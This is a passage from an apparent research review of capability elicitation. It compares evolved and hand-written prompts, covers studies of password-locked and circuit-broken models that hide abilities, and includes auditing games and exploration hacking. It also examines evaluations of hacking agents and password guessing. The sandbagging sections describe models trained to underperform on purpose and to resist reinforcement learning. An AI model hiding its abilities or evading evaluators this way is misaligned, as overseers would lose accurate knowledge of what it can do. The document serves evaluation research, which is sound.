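| GLM 5, algebra | 33 | 35 | 34 |
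| GLM 5, science | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, algebra | 11 | 19 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 28 | 30 | 29 |

The careful prompt beat the evolved one in three of the six comparisons, each time by a single question. The evolved prompt had one sizeable lead, on algebra, where GPT-5.4-mini solved five more problems with it. The largest difference in the table came from the careful prompt, written by a person, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's algebra score from 11 to 19. The evolved prompt borrowed from another model did not match it, though a search on Claude itself might have done better.

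The third study, by Giummarra and colleagues, is the most favourable to search, because GEPA beat the manual prompt on competition mathematics for both models. Even so, prompt search seems to help reasoning models less, at least on question-and-answer benchmarks. These models already do much of what they once needed a good prompt to do, and many of the tests are nearly too easy for them. Both reasons apply less to long tasks with tools, where a model can fail because it chose a poor plan or stopped too soon. These benchmark comparisons include no such tasks.

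## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Comparing two prompts on a benchmark shows which one elicits better performance from a model, but not how far both fall short, because nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could reach. Researchers can get around this by training a model to do well when the prompt contains a secret password and badly otherwise. They can then measure the model's performance with the password and test how close an elicitation method comes to that level without it.

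Suppose a password-locked model solves 20% of a set of problems without the password and 80% with it. A method that raises the score without the password to 50% has recovered half of the hidden ability, because (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5.

### How few demonstrations unlock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this design in 2024, partly because researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which elicitation had failed. To lock a model, they trained it to give good answers to problems that included the password and to imitate a much weaker model on problems that didn't. On most tasks, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. Without the password, the locked model makes the kind of mistakes a weak model makes, so an evaluator has little reason to be suspicious of its answers.

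The researchers password-locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. On bug explanations, the fine-tuned model still scored far below what it scored with the password.

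The demonstrations have to be good to recover a locked model's full ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their full ability. This is a problem for tests of abilities that exceed those of the people or models writing the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

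Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and fine-tuning on mathematics could unlock programming, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set were not very effective at unlocking the hidden abilities.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and then training on 64 answers, correct ones where possible. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and bug explanation. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reinforce. When they locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no good answers to reinforce.

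Reinforcement learning is the closest of these methods to evolutionary prompt search, since both work by trying things and keeping what scores well. Because reinforcement learning failed on mathematics, prompt search might fail too.

### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models with hidden abilities. Activation steering changes a model's intermediate values as it runs, without changing its weights. The tasks were code generation and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark.

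The study used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher variant, circuit-broken models, which undergo a second round of training that scrambles their internal activity whenever the password is missing. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but activation steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. Prompting methods included putting five worked examples before the question and prefill, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights (LoRA), and their own method, which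 trains adjustments to a few selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of the same Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
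| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. On the circuit-broken base model, prefill scored 60.8% and worked examples only 26.8%, so an evaluator who tried only worked examples would have missed much of what the model could do. On the circuit-broken instruct model, LoRA did better than either prompting method, but its results varied by about 11 points from run to run.

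The results here probably understate how well fine-tuning works. Niyigaba and colleagues describe it as needing only a small number of demonstrations, and they drew theirs from a pool of 400 general-knowledge questions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock multiple-choice answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got much better results from fine-tuning in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. It recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

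Le and colleagues also found a form of activation steering that works. *The Elicitation Game* added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Le and colleagues instead measured the activation along one direction while the model was unlocked, then set it to that value when the model was locked. On the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, this recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two Mistral models and 44% in a Gemma model.

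The method depends on first observing the model working honestly. A handful of answers to grade-school science questions, given while the password had unlocked the model, was enough to recover about 90% of the hidden WMDP ability. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging has no such password, and a version of the method that never used it recovered only about 28%.

Steering did much worse on the circuit-broken variant. On the version Le and colleagues built, their method left the model slightly worse than before, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. On the released version, their method seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the model's choice of answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the true recovery at 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore greatly overstate how well elicitation would work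 on tasks that require several coherent paragraphs or a working program.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

In the studies above, the researchers knew which models were locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which (Cedar and Oak) hid abilities. A second team had to find out which models hid abilities, and on which tasks, without knowing how the first team had made them.

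Cedar underperformed on almost everything. The first team had trained it to match a much smaller model's probabilities for each next word, not just the words the smaller model chose. Its password was a sequence of reserved symbols placed before the instructions. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was two-space indentation in the descriptions of its tools, and it did badly when they had the usual four spaces.

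The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. It judged only one of the five models correctly and named Cedar as the only model fit for release.

Prompting caused much of the difficulty. Cedar gained less from it than some of the harmless models, and different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the team had no sound way to tell a suspicious gain from an ordinary one. It also had too many combinations of model, task and prompt to repeat each test often enough. One prompt did raise Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 percentage points. The password raised it by 13, so if the prompt's gain was real, it recovered more than half of Oak's hidden performance.

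The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct demonstration per task, written by a stronger model. This always raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises, and had judged two of the five models correctly when it finished. Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points.

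Oak's gain is almost three times as large as the gain its password produced, so the demonstration must have done more than unlock a hidden ability. The harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. Part of the gain also came from selection, because the team kept the training stage that scored highest on the evaluation.

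Whether training revealed an ability or added to one matters when an evaluator wants to know what the released model can already do for someone who can only send it prompts. It may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous the model could become. A prompt that works is direct evidence of what the released model can do, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

Fine-tuning also has to be on the right task. Fine-tuning on one science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe, but the same approach had almost no effect on Oak, which hid only one skill. Training the models not to refuse requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not reveal the hidden abilities of either model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on demonstrations of the evaluated task, but this requires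 access to the weights and someone able to produce a correct demonstration.

### What evolutionary search would face

No public study appears to have run an evolutionary prompt search on password-locked models and measured how much of the hidden ability it recovered. The closest is *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), which found that automated prompt attacks often got locked models to stop refusing, but counted any answer as a success, whether or not it was correct.

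It is therefore unknown whether evolutionary search would recover more of a hidden ability than five worked examples do, how many rollouts it would need, or how often it would miss an ability that is there. An evaluator would need to know how often such misses happen before treating a failed search as evidence that the ability is absent.

Evolutionary search is likely to struggle with a well-made password lock, because selection only works when some prompts score better than others. Suppose the password is eight random lowercase letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and a prompt with seven letters right scores no better than one with none. A search with 4,000 rollouts has practically no chance of finding the password. If the score rose with each correct letter, a search that changed one letter at a time would need at most 208 tries.

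The search methods described earlier can't make progress if every prompt scores zero. EvoPrompt's formula for choosing parents divides zero by zero, and GEPA rejects every revision because none beats its parent. The language model that reads the failed attempts could still suggest new ideas, but the search couldn't recognize a promising one and build on it.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning has the same weakness. GRPO, which Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, rates each attempt against the average of its group. If all eight attempts in a group score zero, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

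Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding high-scoring actions on chosen tasks. The models did so on biosecurity and AI-research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the abilities. They did not test prompt search. It might have one advantage here, because a model that avoids the right actions under one wording may not avoid them under another, but the search would still have to find such a wording by luck.

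On multiple-choice questions, a locked model scores at chance with any prompt that fails to unlock it, but noise can make some of these prompts look better than others. With 20 questions and four options each, a guessing model scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of nine useless prompts would score about 39%. A search would keep that prompt and generate new ones from it, although it had unlocked nothing.

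Partial credit can help when a partly correct prompt earns part of the score. A hacking task, for example, might award points for finding the vulnerable service even if the model never breaks in. In Greenblatt and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, graded scores sped up training somewhat but left the results largely unchanged. Partial credit for the task doesn't help find a password, because a nearly correct password doesn't improve the model's performance on any part of the task.

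Le and colleagues found similar all-or-nothing behaviour inside a small locked model. As they moved its internal activity from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed flat for about half the distance and then rose steeply. A search that scored only the model's answers would have detected no progress over the first half.

Chaudhary (2026) found in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* that optimized prompts can also push scores far down. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

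### How a planted ability differs from a missed one

In ordinary under-elicitation, the wording that helps is usually related to the task. A model that fails at multiplication may improve a little if the prompt tells it to be careful and a lot if the prompt tells it to write out the partial products. A search can build on the first prompt to reach the second. A password is unrelated to the task, and a prompt doesn't score better for being close to it. If evolutionary search failed to find a password, that would be weak evidence about whether it can find the better instructions that evaluators usually miss.

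In other ways, a planted ability is too easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the task shortly before hiding the skill, and they suspect this made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden ability would be. Their locked models also followed a simple rule, whereas a real model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways. Because the locked models still made a fair attempt at each task, reinforcement learning usually had some successes to build on, but a real model might not produce any.

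They checked part of this with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned the task first and the lock afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number, which suggests that the main results don't depend entirely on adding the lock late.

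The main caveat for prompt search is that Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to block clever prompts, so they call their models a "poor fit" for testing prompting methods. When worked examples or a few opening words unlock such a model, the reason may be that the lock is weak. The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* have the same problem, which the circuit-broken variant is an attempt to fix. A fair test of evolutionary search would need a lock that resists simple prompts but gives way gradually as prompts improve.

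Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from their models than from real sandbagging models, which might resist in ways that a trained automatic response can't. But real sandbagging models might also be easier to detect. Training determined when Cedar and Oak would underperform, whereas a model that decides this for itself may have to reason about it in text that evaluators can read. Cedar and Oak also came from the same Llama model, so the results may not hold for others.

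How researchers hide an ability also matters. They can train a model to underperform or instruct it to. Le and colleagues found that these two kinds of sandbagging depend on almost unrelated directions in the model's internal activity. A correction derived from instructed sandbagging recovered almost none of the ability hidden by training.

Prompting is just as inconsistent across models that have been told to underperform. In tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, five worked examples raised the score of one such model, Qwen3-32B, from 27% to 73% on general-knowledge questions, but lowered the score of another, Mistral-24B, from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning raised Mistral's score to 68% and Qwen's to an average of 64%, although Qwen's results varied by about 19 points between runs. An evaluator who used only worked examples would have detected Qwen's hidden ability but badly underestimated Mistral's.

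## Tests on offensive cybersecurity tasks

Password-locked models are artificial, and most question-and-answer benchmarks test harmless skills. Most public evidence on dangerous skills comes from computer security, where researchers have tried both evolutionary search and simpler ways of improving prompts.

### Why hacking exercises suit a search

The usual test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The organizers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the agent has to find and submit it. A script checks the submitted string, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

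*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that real attackers get similarly clear feedback, for instance when a database returns records it should have withheld. They can also make enough money to justify spending heavily on computing.

Many targets also allow unlimited retries. An attacker can copy a program to their own computer and start every attempt from the same state. Wei and colleagues call this kind of environment non-stateful. They call an environment stateful if attempts can change it, as when a website locks an account after several failed logins, and there an attacker may get only one good chance. A search that learns from failed attempts needs an environment it can reset, which CTF challenges usually provide.

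Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *CyberEvolver* that each solved case is valuable in itself. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, even if the same method would work nowhere else.

But automatic checks can be wrong. Fan and colleagues found that CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities in web software, could count changes that WordPress made to its own database during startup as a successful attack. They fixed this before running their tests. A search that tries many prompt variants has more chances to score well because of such a fault.

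A model may also pass the check with a flag it remembers from its training data, which doesn't show that it can hack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison with live competitions in which removing 71 cases of memorization lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points.

### What people achieved by hand

Careful manual work can greatly improve a hacking agent. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) spent several weeks improving an agent for InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges from a high school competition. Their best agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%, but on somewhat different sets of tasks, and the 29% came from a different model, Gemini 1.0.

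Their results for GPT-4o alone give a fairer comparison. With a basic agent, it solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the improved agent, it solved 79 in five attempts. The improved agent wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan, had more software available and could take 30 steps per attempt instead of 10.

Turtayev and colleagues also removed parts of their best agent one at a time. It solved 3 fewer tasks without the planning step and 8 fewer without a feature that forces the model's replies into a format the software can read. Some of what looked like a lack of hacking skill was therefore trouble with formatting.

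The researchers suspected that the models had seen some of the challenges in training. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got 9 right, although 7 of those may just have been easy. They could not determine whether the models had seen the challenges before, but they believe the improvement is real.

An automatic search that starts from a basic agent has to beat this kind of manual work, not just its own starting score.

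### What eight GPU-hours can buy

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, on tasks from InterCode-CTF. After excluding 10 broken tasks, they used 54 of the remaining 90 for development and 36 for testing. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. A round is one reply from the model and the result of any command in it.

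The budget was 8 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work. Renting one for that long would cost less than $36. The table shows the five methods compared.

| Method | What changes | Use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts afresh | Up to 33 attempts at each task |
| More rounds | The agent can take more steps per attempt | No further gain beyond 40 rounds, which cost 2.5 GPU-hours |
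| Prompt refinement | The model adds advice to the task prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts at each task |
| Self-training | The model trains on its own successful attempts | 7.1 GPU-hours, including testing |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the program that organizes its work | About 2 GPU-hours per revision |

In prompt refinement, the model reads its earlier advice and the record of its latest failure, then writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try. The agent then retries the task with the note in its prompt.

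Prompt refinement did best within the budget, ahead of repeated attempts. It raised the success rate from a baseline of 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

However, the 58% is for one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. To see what the advice itself added, we have to compare refinement with the same number of plain attempts. We can do this with an appendix to the study, which gives the average number of test tasks, out of 36, that remained unsolved.

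| Attempts | Unsolved with prompt refinement | Unsolved with plain attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.20 | 15.08 |
| 2 | 11.20 | 11.51 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 10.14 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 6.99 |

After ten attempts, refinement was ahead of plain repetition by 0.29 tasks. Ten plain attempts raised the success rate from 58% to 81%, a relative gain of about 39%, so most of the headline improvement comes from repeated attempts.

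The first row shows roughly how noisy the results are. The agent has no advice on its first attempt, so the two columns should match, but they differ by 1.12 tasks, which is more than refinement's lead at any later point. Refinement may well be better than plain repetition, since it was ahead from the second attempt on, but these figures don't establish that, because the counts are cumulative and an early lead tends to persist.

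Wei and colleagues' explanation for the improvement has a similar problem. They conclude that refinement helped the agent follow the required format, because failures caused by badly formatted output fell from 2.90 tasks to 0.20 over ten rounds. But such failures also fell with plain attempts, from 2.38 to 0.10. Refinement may have helped more with failures caused by the agent repeating the same command, which fell from 0.9 to 0.6 with refinement and from 0.89 to 0.80 without it, though the numbers are too small to draw a firm conclusion.

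In the study's worked example, the agent had to decode a scrambled message. The advice was mostly about guessing keys, but the message used a simple alphabet shift. The agent solved the task, though it is hard to tell whether the advice helped or the agent was just luckier on another attempt.

### What the refined prompts prove

The method that Wei and colleagues tested is related to genetic search but is not a form of it. It keeps one line of advice instead of a population, and it never compares two prompts and discards the worse one. Each note builds on the previous one, whether or not the previous one helped.

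The prompt search also uses failures on the same task it is trying to solve. A correct flag proves that the model can solve that task with that prompt, unless the model remembered or guessed the flag. The result does not show that the prompt would help on any other task, because nobody tried the prompts elsewhere. An evaluator therefore can't treat the 81% as a success rate for new challenges of the same kind, even if they allow ten attempts.

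On the other hand, the tested model wrote all of its own advice, so a stronger model could not have added knowledge that Qwen lacked. That could have happened when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote mathematics prompts for another Qwen model. Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded outside help because it would make it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model. Their solved tasks are therefore clearer evidence of what the model itself can do.

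The study tested prompt refinement only on the high-school challenges. On two harder sets, the unimproved agent solved about 3% of tasks (NYU CTF) and about 7% (Cybench) in one attempt. It is unknown whether advice from failed attempts would help on these sets, and a model that is far from a solution may have little to learn from its failures.

### When the attacker gets one chance

Prompt refinement and repeated attempts help little against a target that retains the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker has to prepare, perhaps by building a copy of the target to practise on, and then succeed on the first try. Wei and colleagues therefore measured success on a single attempt separately.

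Workflow refinement resembles evolutionary search more closely than prompt refinement does. The model generates new versions of the agent's program, receives each version's score on the 54 development tasks, and uses the scores to generate more. The improvement carried over to the 36 test tasks, where the average number unsolved fell from 16.2 to 13.2 after two revisions. It was 13.4 after nine revisions, so the later revisions did not improve this average further.

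The evidence on self-training is less clear. Wei and colleagues report that a model trained for five passes over 33 successful attempts consistently beat the original on the test tasks. But they also counted slightly more unsolved tasks for the trained model, 16.8 compared with 16.2 for the original.

An evaluator who reports only a ten-attempt score could badly misjudge the threat to targets that do not reset between attempts. For such targets, the most important test of an evolved prompt is whether it works on targets the search has never seen.

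### Repeated attempts in earlier reports

Wei and colleagues also checked which methods seven earlier reports had used. Four came from the researchers who built the hacking benchmarks and agents InterCode, NYU CTF, Cybench and EnIGMA. The other three were OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a joint report by the UK and US AI safety institutes on OpenAI's o1.

| Report | Repeated attempts | Varied the number of rounds | Prompt refinement |
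|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode (2023) | No | Yes, 1 to 10 | No |
| NYU CTF (2024) | Yes, 5 | No | No |
| Cybench (2024) | Yes, 3 | No | No |
| EnIGMA (2025) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Yes, 12 | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Yes, 30 | No | No |
| UK and US institutes, o1 (2024) | Yes, 10 | Yes, 1 to 100 | No |

Five of the seven used repeated attempts, including all three reports from developers and government institutes. None used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. The table covers only automatic refinement, so it doesn't show how much work people put into writing the prompts beforehand. It also stops in early 2025.

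Plain attempts scored almost as well as refinement, so the omission may have made little difference to these evaluators' results, at least on easy tasks. As a simpler minimum, Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

### A population of agents

CyberEvolver is closer to genetic search, because it keeps several versions of an agent and creates new versions from the more promising ones. It starts from a simple agent and works on one target at a time. After a failure, a language model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites parts of the agent, including its general instructions, its rules for using the command line, its notes on techniques and the way it presents command results.

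A search that scores only success or failure has no basis for choosing between prompts when all of them fail. CyberEvolver addresses this by having a language model rate each failed attempt from 0 to 100 for how far it got. The search uses these ratings to decide which agents to revise, but only verified successes count in the results, so a mistaken rating can waste attempts without inflating the final score.

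Fan and colleagues tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks, one of them in two versions. With at most 16 attempts per target, CyberEvolver's success rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than that of 16 plain attempts by the starting agent. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens. Plain repetition had almost stopped helping by then, as the success rate rose only 1.4 points between the fourth attempt and the sixteenth.

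This is much stronger evidence for learning from failure than the small difference found by Wei and colleagues. But CyberEvolver changes more than the prompt, so the gain can't all be credited to wording. One comparison helps separate the effect of wording from that of the other changes. In it, Fan and colleagues adapted ACE, which maintains a written playbook of advice, to revise one playbook per target over 16 attempts. The table gives the percentage of targets that the model Kimi-K2.5 solved.

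| Benchmark | 16 plain attempts | Revised playbook | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 39.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 |
| AutoPenBench | 60.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| CVE-Bench, without a description of the flaw | 20.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

Written advice beat plain repetition on two benchmarks and lost on the third. The agents differed somewhat, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the advice. Still, the results suggest that notes from earlier failures are an unreliable substitute for a broader search.

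CyberEvolver also scored 14.0 points higher than the best human-designed agent for each benchmark. But those agents had only 4 attempts per target. Fan and colleagues argue that more attempts would have closed little of the gap, because their own starting agent gained little after its fourth attempt.

Fan and colleagues did not test whether an agent evolved on one target does better on another, but they did try ACE with a single playbook shared across targets. This setup did worse than four plain attempts by the starting agent in 9 of 16 comparisons. Advice drawn from one target may be useless or misleading on the next.

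The models in this study are also far from the strongest available. Fan and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90% of the tasks it attempted on an older version of CVE-Bench, which leaves a prompt search much less room to raise the score.

### Evolved prompts for guessing passwords

Password guessing is another task that a program can score and repeat without limit. An attacker who has stolen a database of scrambled passwords can test guesses offline, where no website will lock the account. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) introduced PassLLM, a family of language models fine-tuned on leaked passwords. It reported that the prompt's content had "minimal impact" on the results, according to a later study that disputes the claim.

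*LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing* (Mazin, Zorin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search, to improve the one-line prompt of a small PassLLM model with about half a billion parameters. OpenEvolve keeps three separate populations of prompts, which occasionally exchange their best ones. Within each population, it keeps good prompts of different kinds, such as short and long ones, so that one style doesn't take over.

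The score was the share of passwords in a test set that the model guessed exactly. Each search ran for 100 rounds, with different language models writing the new prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Average over the search | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no search | – | 2.02% |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 4.13% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.79% | 7.58% |
| Two larger models together | 6.89% | 8.48% |

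Mazin and colleagues chose the best prompts on the same test set they used to report results, so selection bias has probably inflated the best scores. They also ran each search only once, on one collection of passwords. Selection bias can't explain the whole gain, though, because in the third search the model guessed more than three times as many passwords with the average prompt as with the original. With some prompts in the other two searches it guessed none, so the wording clearly matters for this model and data.

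The case for evolutionary search is weaker. The search with two models found a large improvement in its first round, and the local search reached its best score within ten rounds. A few rewrites by a language model or a person might have done nearly as well. Mazin and colleagues compared their results only with the original one-line prompt, not with a careful hand-written alternative. They suggest that Zou and colleagues saw little effect because the prompts that Zou and colleagues compared were all about equally specific.

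Even with the best prompt, the model guessed fewer than 9% of the passwords. The study also tested a narrow, specially trained model, so its results are weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would respond to a similar search.

### SpecterOps's trial of GEPA

*Prompt Engineering for Security Agents* (Chester, 2026), from the security firm SpecterOps, presents the firm's use of GEPA on a hacking agent as a small demonstration, with seven web challenges for training and three for validation. SpecterOps used GPT-5.5-Cyber both to attempt the challenges and to revise the prompts, partly because it was less likely to refuse. The search used 250 evaluations.

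The agent scored zero on a challenge it failed to solve and up to 1 on one it solved, with higher scores for using fewer steps and less time. The baseline prompt already solved all three validation challenges, so the search could raise the score only by making the agent more efficient. The winning prompt from the search raised the average score from 0.865 to 0.891, scoring slightly lower than the baseline on one challenge and higher on the other two.

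The trial therefore contains no evidence that search revealed a hacking ability the baseline prompt had missed. Even the gain in efficiency could be luck. Of the 22 other prompts Chester lists, 17 had a lower average than the baseline, and the winner was the best of them on just three challenges. Chester did not test the winning prompt on new challenges. The baseline may not be the original prompt, because the results table lists it as the offspring of an earlier one.

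The winning prompt was far longer than the original and included hints about particular challenges from the trial. Chester acknowledges that it had overfitted and blames the tiny number of challenges. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found the same problem in a test of GEPA on general command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first set of tasks and to 195 after a second, and most of the added text was lessons about individual tasks. The lessons from the first set lowered performance on the second.

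Longer prompts don't necessarily help hacking agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes an agent that solved about 87% of 15 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, with no significant difference between using 55 and 4,147 lines of background text.

### Biology and chemistry

No published study appears to have run an evolutionary prompt search on a test of biological or chemical weapons capabilities and compared the result with a good hand-written prompt. Developers may have done so privately, since they have reason not to publish prompts that make a model better at such tasks.

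Jang and colleagues come closest with their biosecurity tests, but they used reinforcement learning. They chose it partly because prompts may not bring out the worst a model can do, especially if anyone can download the model and train it further.

Biology and chemistry tests are also less suited to search than hacking exercises. A program can mark multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but a right answer is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. Checking a laboratory plan properly takes an expert or an actual experiment, which is too slow for a search that needs hundreds of rollouts. A language model could grade the plans instead, but a search can find prompts that exploit the grader. Results from hacking exercises therefore can't simply be applied to biology and chemistry, where the model can learn much less from a failed attempt and success is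 much harder to verify.

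## Published practice: how evaluators and developers choose prompts

Official guidance now allows evaluators to use automatic prompt search, but no government institute or leading developer appears to have reported using evolutionary search in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Published practice mostly concerns the steps surrounding prompt choice, such as separating tuning from testing, switching off safeguards and recording what evaluators tried.

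### What the guidance asks for

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It spent two months standardizing its experiments and produced a checklist for its researchers, who have to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. In a prompt experiment, the baseline would be the score with an ordinary prompt. Researchers need it to measure how much a better prompt raises the score.

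AISI also requires its researchers to keep test data from leaking into the tuning process, and to report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI wants negative results reported so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Reporting them also helps because a record of successes alone would make elicitation look more effective than it is.

AISI's standard for prompts is "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance", including step-by-step reasoning. Nobody can try every wording, so researchers still have to judge when to stop. The published summary of the protocol doesn't mention automatic search, set a number of attempts or add a margin for under-elicitation.

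*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, and wrote the document for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The document says that evaluators "can iterate on prompts either manually or using LLM-based prompt optimisation." GEPA is an example of LLM-based optimisation, though the document names no methods. It also advises evaluators to record each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results.

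The network also recommends dividing the test items into three separate groups: two to five items for informal experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

That split leaves very few tasks for the final test when each task is long. With 20 simulated attacks, an evaluator would keep only four to six. Even a perfect score on five tasks would support only the claim that the model's true success rate is at least about 55%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of solving all five.

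The proportions may also be backwards for a prompt search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, GEPA found equally good prompts with small and large validation sets, but a precise estimate of the result required hundreds of fresh questions. An evaluator with 500 questions might do better to search on 100 and keep 400 for the estimate. The network, however, calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more.

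The network says evaluators should always grade different models' outputs in the same way, but need not always give the models the same prompt. A prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what the model can do. This sensibly addresses the problem with leaderboards such as HELM, where one fixed prompt understated some models' abilities much more than others'. However, evaluators who tailor prompts should presumably put similar effort into each model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in effort.

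The network asks evaluators to run several trials per item but doesn't set a number. Evaluators should balance the number against their budget and explain whether they count any success or average over all attempts. It also asks them to say whether the developer's safeguards were on or off, and why. The document excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and gives no margin for under-elicitation.

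It also mostly leaves out agents, and refers readers who test them to other documents, including an example protocol by METR. This is a large gap because agents carry out the long hacking tasks where a prompt might matter most.

The document builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST says consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

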